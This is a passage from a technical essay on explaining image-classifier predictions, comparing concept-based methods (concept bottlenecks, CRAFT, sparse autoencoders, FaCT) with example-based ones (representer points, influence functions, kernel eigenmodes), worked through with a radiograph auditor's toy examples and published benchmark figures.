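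If she hadn't thought of the tag, the residual would be (0, −1, 1) and would contribute 3 of the 4 points. She could then tell that something was missing from her list, though not what. But she could miss this if most of the young wrists in her labelled images also had tags, so that the "young wrist" direction came out as (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its coefficient would be 1.1 and its contribution 5.5, while the residual would contribute −1. The total would still be 4, but the wrist would seem to account for all of it. The arithmetic guarantees only that the contributions add up to the total, not that each direction is named correctly.

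Zhou and colleagues used 660 objects and object parts as concepts. In one photograph of a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, while the residual contributed 40.2%. Some results look like faults, such as one network's use of "airplane" to predict "crosswalk" and "sofa" to predict "market". For another network that classified scenes, the residual averaged 65.9%, so the named concepts left out most of what determined its scores. Zhou and colleagues add that the residual might not shrink to zero even with a vast list of concepts, because some features may not match anything people have a name for.

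### Building the concepts in

A strict concept bottleneck leaves no residual, since the network computes its output from the concept values alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one such network to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and another to identify 200 bird species. The first used ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the second used 112 attributes such as wing colour. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer to have one number per concept and train each number to match human labels.

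The part that predicts the concepts and the part that predicts the label can learn independently, one after the other, or jointly. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. Joint training lets the network adjust the concept values to suit the task, and the designer chooses how much weight to give concept accuracy. On the bird task, the error rate was 19.9% with joint training, 24.0% with independent training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the knee task, the bottleneck versions did as well as the ordinary network or slightly better.

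The main advantage is that a user can change a concept value and see how the prediction changes. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can correct that value and the network will recalculate the grade. In a simulation, replacing two of the ten values with the true ones reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Changing the bone spur value also explains the prediction, because it shows whether the grade would have been lower without the spur.

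This explanation is only useful if the concept values match their labels. When Koh and colleagues gave the knee concepts too little weight in joint training, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the model's final predictions slightly worse. The predicted values still carried information about severity, but they no longer matched the concepts well.

A concept's value can also be accurate for the wrong reason. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority label for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having them. A network can then get "black wings" right by recognising a crow, even if its wings are hidden. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended? (2021)* reports that the concepts in such models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

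Labelling every training image with concepts is expensive. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, describes later designs that take a list of concepts from an outside resource and turn each word into a vector with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested bottleneck models on a benchmark with synthetic robots. Most became more accurate when a user corrected their concepts, but they could become less accurate when the concept set was automated.

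Three of the designs in that benchmark also give the label predictor information from the image beyond the listed concepts. When the list left out the shape of the robots' feet, these designs could in principle have recovered it from the image. But even with perfect corrections to the other concepts, none of them outperformed an ordinary network.

### Concepts from factorised activations

Methods that discover concepts don't require the auditor to have thought of the tag. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, start with all the images that a network assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly, and cut them into crops. They compute an activation vector for each crop and stack the vectors as the rows of a table A. Then they look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to A:

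A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a feature direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each direction in one crop. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative entries in U or W, so the directions cannot cancel each other out and each crop becomes a mixture of parts. It requires activation vectors without negative entries, which many networks produce because they set negative numbers to zero.

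The activation vector of the auditor's radiograph might be factorised as 1 × (3, 1, 0) + 4 × (0, 0, 1). The class weights give these two directions scores of 0.5 and 1, so the total is 0.5 + 4 − 0.5 = 4, as before. IBD splits the class weights into concepts, whereas factorisation splits the activation vector. Both methods turn the dot product of the weights and activations into a sum over concepts.

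This sum is only available if the remaining layers are linear. Earlier layers require another way to measure how much each concept matters. Fel and colleagues object to TCAV's use of gradients because gradients in neural networks are noisy, and become noisier further from the output. They instead use Sobol indices, a tool from sensitivity analysis. They vary the amounts of all the concepts and measure how much of the resulting variation in the class score depends on each one.

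In one example from Fel and colleagues, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow. If a concept is hard to understand, they take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorise their activation vectors from an earlier layer, where the concept's components may still be separate.

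The factorisation is designed to reproduce the activation vectors, so it may not preserve the network's predictions. An error along a class's weights may change the predicted class, even though an equally large error at right angles to them would leave that class's score unchanged. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a network had classified correctly and replaced their activation vectors with CRAFT's reconstructions. The network then classified only 40% of the "train" images correctly.

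FACE adds a penalty for any difference between the predictions from the original and the reconstructed vectors, and it kept accuracy at 100% for every class in that test. The penalty can also change the explanation. For a set of rabbit pictures, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. Matching the predictions rules out concepts that lose information needed for those predictions, but I don't expect it to settle every such disagreement, because different sets of directions can give the same predictions.

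### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT finds a separate set of concepts for each class, while a sparse autoencoder learns one dictionary of directions for all classes. The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation vector has entries, because a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. This suggests that networks store more features than they have entries by letting the features' directions overlap.

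Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, set out the standard design. An encoder turns an activation vector f into a longer list z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of f:

z = σ(E(f − b)), f̂ = Dz + b

E and D are tables of learned weights, b is a learned vector, and σ is a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and it gives the amount of one feature direction, which is the matching column of D. In the basic version, training minimises

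‖f − f̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The squared difference keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The other term penalises large entries in z, so most are zero for any given input. Without this penalty, a dictionary this large could copy the activation vectors using meaningless directions. Other versions keep only the K largest latents or learn a threshold for each one. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 directions, with K set to 8, 16 or 32.

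Neither term in the loss involves the class score or human concepts, so Bhusal and colleagues' objection to plain factorisation applies here too, and the directions may not match concepts people would recognise. Klotz and colleagues list three kinds of mismatch. One concept can split across several latents, as when "striped belly" becomes one latent for stripes and another for bellies. A general latent can have gaps that more specialised latents fill. Concepts that usually occur together can merge into one latent.

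Merging is probably the worst of these problems for the auditor. If every young hand in the training data has a tag and no other hand does, one latent for "young tagged hand" can replace separate latents for "young hand" and "tag", and the penalty favours fewer active latents. The dictionary would then include the tag only as part of that combined latent.

A method can combine chosen and discovered concepts. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ties some units to concepts that the user specifies and leaves 36 others free to capture whatever remains. It trains the units tied to specified concepts on two signals, whether the concept is in the image and where.

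### How a direction gets its name

Researchers can name a discovered direction by finding the concept in a labelled dataset that best matches it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues did this for single units in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). They measured how well each unit's activity aligned with labelled colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes, and named the unit after the best match. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that this name can change with the probe dataset.

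Other tools take names from a vocabulary of ordinary words. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used one that compares a direction's activity across images with CLIP's response to each word. For each of six directions involved in a confusion between basketball and volleyball, the researchers picked the best of the tool's top three suggestions. The chosen names included "balls", "jerseys" and "basketball", but the name for a direction the researchers had labeled "limbs" after looking at the images was "flexible".

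Most often, a person looks at the images that activate the direction most and guesses what they share. Ding and colleagues describe this as current practice for sparse autoencoders in vision models, and Fel and colleagues interpret each factor from the crops with the highest amounts of it. Readers of a concept-based explanation therefore often see a row of examples, with or without a label.

In one respect, these examples are easier to interpret than nearest neighbours, which can resemble the auditor's radiograph in any way. The top images for a direction need only share a high value along that direction. They may differ in everything else, which makes the common property stand out. But this fails when two properties always occur together. In the tampered training set, the top images for a tag direction and for a young-bone direction could both be young hands with tags, and an auditor who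 expects bones would probably name both directions after bones. The top images also show only what produces the direction's highest values, and weaker activity may have other causes.

Marking the responsible pixels helps distinguish a tag from a wrist, but it helps less with properties that occupy the same place, such as the colour and shape of a ball.

### Contributions that add up

CRAFT and ordinary sparse autoencoders analyze a trained network without being part of its calculation, so they need a separate estimate of each concept's importance. FaCT, a network designed by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, removes this step by making the sparse autoencoder part of the calculation. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so anything it fails to capture can't affect the output.

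FaCT's later layers are B-cos layers, which don't add constants as ordinary layers do. Instead of setting negative numbers to zero, they multiply each weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the weights and the input, so the output is large only if the two point in similar directions. For any particular input, each layer is equivalent to multiplying by a table of numbers, and a stack of layers is equivalent to multiplying by one combined table. The class score is therefore a sum with one term per concept, whichever layer the concepts come from. In one example, a yellow-colour concept from an early layer contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The same property lets one trace each concept's activity back to individual pixels.

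The drawback is that adding the autoencoder creates a new network, whose accuracy on ImageNet was up to 3 percentage points lower than that of the same B-cos network without it.

The contributions add up exactly to the output, but removing a concept can change the output by a different amount than its contribution, because the combined table depends on the input. Take a single unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and two concepts with values 3 and 4. The weighted sum is 5 and the cosine is 1, so the output is 5, of which the concepts contribute 1.8 and 3.2. If the second concept is set to zero, the weighted sum falls to 1.8 and the cosine falls to 0.6. If the power is 1, the output is then 1.08, so removing a concept that contributed 3.2 lowered the output by 3.92. The contributions are still a good guide to importance. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution,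 the score fell faster than with orderings based on gradients or Sobol indices.

### Present, correlated or causal

"The network uses the concept" can mean several things, and different methods provide evidence for different meanings. A concept is present if one can read it from the activation vectors. It correlates with the output if the two tend to occur together. It is a cause of the output if changing only the concept changes the output.

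A network can represent a concept that has no effect on its prediction. Suppose the direction (2, 1, 0) in the auditor's network perfectly separates left hands from right hands. Its dot product with the pre-puberty weights (0.5, −1, 1) is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so moving along it never changes the pre-puberty score. Koh and colleagues say that reading a concept accurately is necessary but not sufficient for a sound explanation. Even this condition can fail. When they used linear classifiers to read the bird attributes from an ordinary network, the error rate was about 9%, compared with 3% in the bottleneck models.

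A concept can correlate with a network's predictions even if the network doesn't use it. The bedroom explanation with 37 concepts came from Ramaswamy and colleagues' baseline method, which fits a weighted sum of human concept labels to the model's predictions without using the model's activation vectors. If the auditor applied this method to her tampered data with labels only for bones, "young wrist" would get a large positive coefficient even if the network used only the tag. Ramaswamy and colleagues hope that future methods will include causal explanations.

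| Method | What its numbers measure |
| --- | --- |
| Linear classifier on activation vectors | Presence |
| Network Dissection | Presence, as the match between a unit and a labelled concept |
| Weighted sum of concept labels fitted to predictions | Correlation with the output |
| TCAV | Causal effect inside the network, but only the sign of the effect of a tiny step |
| IBD | Each direction's share of the score in the last layer |
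| Concept bottleneck with edited values | Causal effect of the concept value on the output |
| Matrix factorisation or sparse autoencoder alone | Presence |
| Matrix factorisation with Sobol indices | Causal effect of varying the amounts of the concepts |
| FaCT | Each concept's share of the score, from any layer |

A concept's share of the score is close to its causal effect but can differ from it, as the calculation with the B-cos unit shows. In IBD, the two are equal only when the concept directions are at right angles, because otherwise removing one concept from the activation vector also removes part of the others.

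The causal methods in the table change a number inside the network, not the thing it stands for. Koh and colleagues make this point about their own edits, using a hypothetical model that grades arthritis partly from swelling. Editing the model's predicted swelling value would change the grade, but inducing swelling in a patient would not give them arthritis.

Changing the image itself lies between these two. Klotz and colleagues made pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the latents matched to that attribute responded. These pairs reveal when a latent correlates with an attribute only because the two share a background. The auditor can do the same for the tag by pasting it onto an untagged radiograph and comparing the activation vectors and scores. Making a wrist look younger without changing anything else would be much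 harder.

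## Are the two explanations views of the same calculation?

The two explanations are views of the same calculation for the last layer of a network, if that layer is linear and was trained with an L2 penalty. The class score is then a sum with one term for each pair of training image and feature. Adding up the terms for each image gives an example-based explanation, and adding them up for each feature gives a concept-based one.

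### One table, two sets of totals

For example, a last layer might receive only two features of a hand radiograph. "Shape" measures how young the bones look, and "tag" measures how strongly the hospital tag shows. The layer learns a pre-puberty score from three training images, of which only image A has a tag.

| Training image | Shape | Tag | Target score | Score after training | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
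| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Training minimises half the sum of the squared errors plus half the squared length of the weights w, which is known as ridge regression. The minimum is at w = (0.5, 1). As in the derivation of representer points by Yeh and colleagues, these weights are a sum of the training images' activation vectors, each multiplied by its α. With this loss, α is simply the target minus the score after training:

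0.5 × (1, 2) + 0.25 × (2, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.5, 1)

The auditor's radiograph has the vector (2, 1) in this network, so its score is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. Replacing w with the sum over training images splits the score into six terms. Each term is α times one feature of a training image times the same feature of the auditor's radiograph.

| | Shape | Tag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 | 2 |
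| B | 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −0.5 × 1 × 2 = −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The totals on the right are the example-based explanation, and the totals at the bottom are the concept-based one. Both add up to 2.

An auditor who sees only the totals for A, B and C learns that A matters most, but not that half of A's share comes from the tag. The totals would be the same if A's whole share came from the bones. If she sees only the totals for shape and tag, she learns that the tag contributes half of the score, but not that all of the tag's weight comes from A, so she wouldn't know which image to inspect. She also can't see that the shape total of 1 is the sum of three terms of the same size, one of them negative.

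A real table is too large to read. With the 12,282 hand radiographs and a last layer of 512 numbers, it would have about 6.3 million entries per class. Even the list of row totals can be hard to summarise. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, calculated such totals for several networks and found that most of the score came from the bulk of the training images, each with a small share, and never from a few dominant ones. They conclude that showing only the highest-ranked images, without the distribution they come from, can mislead.

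Anyone who has the activation vectors and the alphas can compute the individual entries. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) refits the last layer as a support vector machine, a classifier that gives most training images an alpha of zero. It then splits each remaining image's share into one term per feature and traces the terms back to pixels. In one case, the split showed that a network had misclassified a slanted handwritten 9 as a 3 while matching parts of the 9 to the three horizontal strokes of 3s in the training set. *Concept Influence* links training data to feature directions in language models.

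### Removing an image

Removing A and retraining on B and C with the same penalty gives weights of about (0.42, 0) and lowers the score from 2 to 0.83. This drop of 1.17 is smaller than A's share of the score, which is 2.

Without A, the tag's weight does fall to zero, since no remaining image has a tag. But fitting the model without A also changes the alphas of B and C. B's share rises from 1 to 1.67, and C's from −1 to −0.83. A share describes how the existing weights add up with every other alpha fixed, whereas removing an image changes the other alphas too.

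Influence functions are meant to estimate the effect of removal, so they can be compared with the true values here.

| Image removed | Share of the score | Fall predicted by the influence function | Actual fall after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0.23 | 1.17 |
| B | 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| C | −1 | −0.13 | −0.15 |

The influence function is least accurate for A, because it treats removal as a small change and A is the only image that determines the tag's weight. With thousands of images the error should usually be smaller, though probably not for an image that is the only one of its kind. B and C have shares of equal size, but removing B changes the score more than twice as much as removing C.

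The actual falls from removing each image separately add up to 1.38, although removing all three would lower the score by 2. So the auditor can have numbers that add up to the score or numbers that give the effect of removing each image, but generally not both. The difference between an image's share and the effect of removing it grows when images duplicate each other. If the training set held two copies of A, the score would be 2.13 and each copy would have a share of 1.11, but deleting one copy would lower the score by only 0.13.

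Recent work still treats removal as a separate problem. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) attributes a model's behaviour to whole training tasks, using a kernel model instead of the usual linear one. Its scores correlated 25% more strongly with leave-one-out estimates than those of existing methods did. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) consider someone who has the trained model but no access to the training algorithm or checkpoints. Instead of removal, they study how sensitive the finished model is to each training example, which they propose to measure by training the model further. This is reasonable for an outside auditor to ask about, but she would not learn from it what the model would have been like without the tagged images.

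Concept shares have the same limitation. If the auditor sets the tag value of her radiograph to 0 and keeps the weights fixed, the score falls by 1, the tag's share. If she instead retrains the layer without the tag feature, the weight on shape rises from 0.5 to 0.79 and the score falls by only 0.43, to 1.57.

### Choosing the axes

Shape and tag were convenient axes, but the same activation vectors can be described with others. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees gives one axis for shape plus tag and another for tag minus shape. The bottom totals are then 2.25 and −0.25 instead of 1 and 1. The totals for A, B and C are still 2, 1 and −1, because rotation doesn't change the dot product of two vectors. It doesn't change the L2 penalty either, so retraining on the rotated features would produce the same scores.

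Example-based explanations therefore don't depend on how anyone divides the space into concepts, which is useful if the auditor's concept list is incomplete. If her list contains only shape, a method with a residual would leave 1 of the 2 points unexplained, and a method that fits the network's three training scores using shape alone would credit shape with 1.67. A's share is 2 in either case. But for the same reason, the shares of A, B and C contain no information about which concept matters.

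Concept directions in real networks are rarely at right angles, and then even a complete list can divide a score in several ways. Suppose tags in the auditor's labelled pictures have again tilted her "young wrist" direction, this time to (1, 0.5), while the tag direction is (0, 1). She can split the class weights between these directions:

(0.5, 1) = 0.5 × (1, 0.5) + 0.75 × (0, 1)

Multiplying by her radiograph's vector gives 1.25 for the wrist and 0.75 for the tag. She can also split the activation vector, which is exactly twice the wrist direction:

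(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0.5) + 0 × (0, 1)

Now the wrist contributes 2 and the tag contributes nothing. Both calculations are exact and use the same network and the same two concepts. They would agree if the concepts were at right angles. So IBD, which splits the weights, and matrix factorisation, which splits the activation vector, could assign the tag different contributions even if they found identical directions.

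Stretching an axis, unlike rotating it, changes the example-based explanation but not the concept-based one. Suppose another network doubles the tag value of every image and halves the tag's weight. Its scores are the same, and the tag still contributes 1. But the dot product of A with the auditor's radiograph rises from 4 to 10, and an alpha of 0.125 for A is now enough to account for the tag's weight. A's share therefore falls from 2 to 1.25. Networks that set negative numbers to zero can be rescaled this way without changing their outputs, so an example-based explanation depends on the scale of the features, which the outputs don't determine.

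### Kernel eigenmodes

The auditor can use the axes that the kernel determines instead of choosing her own. She starts with the similarities between all pairs of training images, which here are dot products.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A kernel eigenmode is a list of numbers, one per image. Multiplying it by the table of similarities between images scales every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Modes with large eigenvalues account for most of the similarity between images. For a dot-product kernel, each mode with a non-zero eigenvalue corresponds to one feature direction, and these directions are perpendicular.

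The stronger mode in this example has direction (0.85, 0.53) and eigenvalue 7.24, and it contributes 2.12 to the score of the auditor's radiograph. The other has direction (−0.53, 0.85) and eigenvalue 2.76, and it contributes −0.12. Neither mode matches shape or tag, because A has both properties. If A's vector were (0, 2), no image would have both, and the modes would be exactly shape and tag.

More generally, the modes of a dot-product kernel match features at right angles if, for each pair of features, the products of their values add up to zero over the dataset. The features must also differ in overall strength, or any rotation of them would fit equally well. On the tampered radiographs, the modes would therefore probably mix the tag with young bones, as a sparse autoencoder's latents might. The auditor could separate the two with a dataset where tags are spread evenly over the ages,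 but she would already have to suspect the tag to assemble it.

Symmetry in the data can also produce modes that people can name. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) studied a small network that adds numbers as on a clock face with 29 hours. Earlier research had found that such a network represents each number by sines and cosines of different frequencies. Lin used the neural tangent kernel, the dot product of gradients from every layer. The kernel's strongest modes came in two blocks of 56, and each block closely matched two families of these waves. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first block scored 27.5 for the waves of one input number. The second scored 26.5 for the waves of the sum, against 1.8 for random directions.

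The first block matched the waves before training began. Moving every number one step round the clock leaves the problem essentially unchanged, and waves are the natural modes of a kernel with that symmetry. A match between an eigenmode and a nameable property is therefore not evidence that the network has learned the property. The second block is more informative, because its match with the waves of the sum was small at first and rose fastest around the time the network suddenly began to solve new problems.

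Lin also tried the method on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 passages from simple children's stories, with equal numbers for each of eight parts of speech. For all eight, the 25 strongest modes at each layer included better detectors than the top 25 directions from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which activation vectors vary most. The best mode for nouns ranked a random noun case above a random other case 99.4% of the time, compared with 96.4% for principal component analysis. The modes also did better on five of six finer properties, such as past tense. Balanced data may have helped, for the reason given above. Lin did not test whether changing a mode changes the model's behaviour, and notes that the results are therefore correlational.

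An eigenmode is an unusually direct link between examples and concepts. To measure a mode in a new input, Lin adds up the input's similarities to the stored examples, weighting each similarity by that example's number in the mode. The sum is a feature, as in a concept-based explanation, but it is defined entirely by examples.

### Beyond the last layer

Like representer points, the table leaves out how the training images shaped the earlier layers. Replacing the two features with the gradients that the neural tangent kernel compares would include those layers and give the table one column per weight. But the columns would no longer correspond to concepts, because a single weight rarely means anything to a person.

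The extended table is exact only in a special case. If a network trained with a squared-error loss is so wide that its weights barely move during training, its tangent kernel stays the same, and the trained network computes a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. But *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains that deep learning theory defines feature learning as a change in the kernel. The theory that makes the two explanations agree for the whole network therefore applies when the network learns no new features, and Lin stresses that realistic models are usually not in this regime.

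The approximation can still be useful. For eight kinds of network, Engel and colleagues fitted weighted sums of tangent-kernel similarities to the training labels. They then compared how these surrogates and the networks ranked test inputs by confidence. The rank correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, meaning that the surrogate and the network ordered about 85% to 94% of pairs the same way. For one image classifier, the correlation was 0.78 with the tangent kernel and 0.63 with last-layer activation vectors. For a language model, it was 0.81 and 0.52, but the last-layer surrogate was more likely than the tangent-kernel surrogate to make the same mistakes as the network. Another network had learned to rely on a yellow square added to a tenth of its training images. Its correlation with the tangent-kernel surrogate was 0.64 on clean images and 0.57 on images with the square.

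These figures look much worse than the correlation of almost 1 that Yeh and colleagues found with last-layer activation vectors. One likely reason is that they fitted their surrogate to the network's outputs instead of the labels. They also used an ordinary correlation, which can be high if most outputs are close to 0 or 1 and the surrogate correctly predicts only which of the two each output is near. Neither result shows that the surrogate divides the score among the training images as the network's training did.

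To test kernels, Tsai and colleagues removed the training examples that, according to each kernel, lowered a prediction's score, up to a tenth of the training set. They then retrained the network and measured how far the score rose. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the average rise was 2.26 with the last-layer kernel and 3.26 with the tangent kernel, compared with 0.14 for random removal. On handwritten digits, the two kernels did about equally well. The last layer seems to miss something in the harder task, though the networks were small and had only two classes to separate.

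Even when a network's features change during training, its output can be written as an exact sum if one follows the whole training run. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) writes the final output as the output before training plus one term for every combination of training example, weight and training step. (Weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step, adds separate terms.) Adding up all the terms for one example gives that example's contribution, and adding up all the terms for one weight gives that weight's contribution. For three small networks, the sums reproduced every classification when the researchers averaged gradients at 100 points along each training step. With 10 points, the sums for one of the networks matched only 75% of its decisions.

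Even these exact shares don't measure the effect of removing an example or a weight. In tests on two image datasets, the shares of examples predicted the behaviour of retrained networks about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, another gradient-based method, but none of the methods did well. The shares of weights were a better guide to the effects of removal. Eichin and colleagues set 70% to 99% of a small network's weights to zero, starting with the least important, and the network remained about as accurate as one produced by a standard method that retrains the network as it removes weights. The worked example suggests that the shares of weights do better because setting a weight to zero leaves the others unchanged, while removing an example and retraining can change all the weights.

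The full set of terms is too large to store for a big network. For a language model with 1.7 billion weights, Eichin and colleagues used 37 checkpoints and added up the gradients over the training examples before calculating the shares. This made the calculation feasible, but the shares can then be assigned only to the model's components, not to individual training examples.

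## Do the cited examples reflect how the model decided?

Any method that ranks training images puts some image at the top of the list, whether or not that image affected the prediction. Researchers check these rankings mainly by changing the network's weights to see whether the ranking changes, or by changing the training data to see whether the prediction changes.

### Three minimal tests

Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests as minimal requirements for explanations by similar examples. They advise against using a method that fails any of them, but a method could pass all three and still be wrong.

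The model randomization test compares how an explanation method ranks the training examples using the trained network and using a network of the same design with random weights. For one test input, the method ranks all the training examples once with each network. The test computes the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. If the correlation is high, the method would cite much the same examples whether or not the network had learned anything.

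The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to belong to the class that the network predicted. The identical subclass test uses a network trained to distinguish only two classes, which are made by randomly merging the original ones. The top-ranked example must still come from the same original class as the test input. For instance, if cats and frogs are both in class A, the top example for a cat should be another cat. Merging at random ensures that no method benefits from fitting a particular taxonomy.

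Hanawa and colleagues used logistic regression and mostly small neural networks on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test inputs. The last two columns of the table give the average share of inputs that passed.

| What the method compares | Measure | Randomization | Same class | Same subclass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw inputs | Squared distance | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
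| Raw inputs | Cosine | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Raw inputs | Dot product | Failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Last-layer activations | Squared distance | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last-layer activations | Cosine | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Last-layer activations | Dot product | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| All layers' activations | Squared distance | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| All layers' activations | Cosine | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
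| All layers' activations | Dot product | Failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Gradients | Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradients | Influence function, as a cosine | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradients | Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Gradients | Dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradients | Cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

(The Fisher kernel is a variant of the influence function with a different matrix in place of the Hessian. The dot product of gradients is what TracIn computes at a single checkpoint, apart from the step size.)

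The cosine of gradients had the highest average on both of the last two tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. Methods that compare raw inputs automatically fail the randomization test, because pixels don't depend on the weights. The methods that use all layers failed it because their correlations were high on some datasets, such as 0.78 for the all-layer cosine on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This is probably because even a network with random weights produces similar activation vectors for images with similar pixels, especially in its early layers.

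The pass mark was fairly lenient. The cosine of last-layer activations passed, although its correlation on one of the table datasets was 0.60. The gradient methods in the table had correlations within about 0.1 of zero on every dataset. An auditor who uses the cosine on a new network can't assume that its ranking depends mainly on what that network learned.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Only the randomization test concerns faithfulness. Hanawa and colleagues present the other two as tests of plausibility. They worry that someone who sees a tool explain a prediction of "cat" by citing a dog will suspect an error and ignore the model even when it is right. That may well be true, but it concerns how people react to the explanation rather than how the model decided.

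A method could score 100% on the class test by looking up the predicted class and returning any training image with that label. The cosine of gradients partly does this. For a linear classifier, this cosine is the product of two others, one between the inputs and one between the errors. The error is the list of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the probability of the labelled class, or of the predicted class for the test input.

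Suppose a network with three classes gives a test image the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so its error is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). A training image of the first class with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has the error (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), whose cosine with the test image's error is 0.98. A training image of the second class with probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) has the error (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), and the cosine is −0.5. Images of the predicted class therefore rank higher because of their labels alone, so the 0.996 on the class test is weak evidence that the cited examples reflect the network's reasons. The rest of the gradient must matter too, because Hanawa and colleagues found that the cosine between errors did no better than chance on the subclass test.

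The problem is starker with raw pixels. On MNIST, the cosine similarity between pixels passed the class test 94% of the time and the subclass test 95% of the time without using the network, because two handwritten 7s look alike.

These tests can also penalise a faithful method. The dog images that Koh and Liang identified as helping their network recognise a fish would fail the class test, even if they did help. The subclass test assumes that the network separates cats from frogs, although nothing in its training required it to. Hanawa and colleagues checked this by plotting activation vectors, and found fairly clear clusters for MNIST but vague ones for CIFAR-10. If a network doesn't separate the two animals, citing a frog to explain its prediction for a cat could be accurate.

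The low scores of influence functions are not enough to conclude that they are unfaithful. On CIFAR-10, the top-ranked image had the right class about 10% of the time, the same as picking at random from ten classes. The cause seems to be gradient length. Turning the influence function into a cosine, which removes the effect of gradient length, doubles its average score, though it reached only 12% to 13% on CIFAR-10.

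It is also easy to pass the randomization test for a bad reason. A program that shuffled the training images, using the network's weights as the random seed, would produce unrelated lists for the two networks. Passing shows that the ranking depends on the weights, but not that this dependence has anything to do with the prediction.

### Comparing influence estimates with retraining

One can check a training image's estimated influence by removing the image and training again. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested estimates this way on a series of increasingly large networks, all with an L2 penalty. They chose one test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. For each, they removed the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, and continued training from the existing weights. The table shows the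 rank correlations between the estimated and actual changes in loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
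| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The small network is the kind Koh and Liang used for their own successful check. Even with this network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. It was also much lower for training images with middling influence scores than for those with the highest scores, so the order further down the list means little.

The L2 penalty raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.97 for a tiny network trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers. But for the highest-loss image with VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was higher without the penalty (0.73) than with it (0.63). An auditor therefore can't tell from the training settings alone whether the estimates will be good.

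On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. It isn't clear how much of this is due to errors in the influence estimates. When they trained the network for two more passes over the data without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. They suggest that such changes can outweigh the effect of removing one image. If so, the retraining results are not a reliable test of the estimates. They recommend removing groups of images instead.

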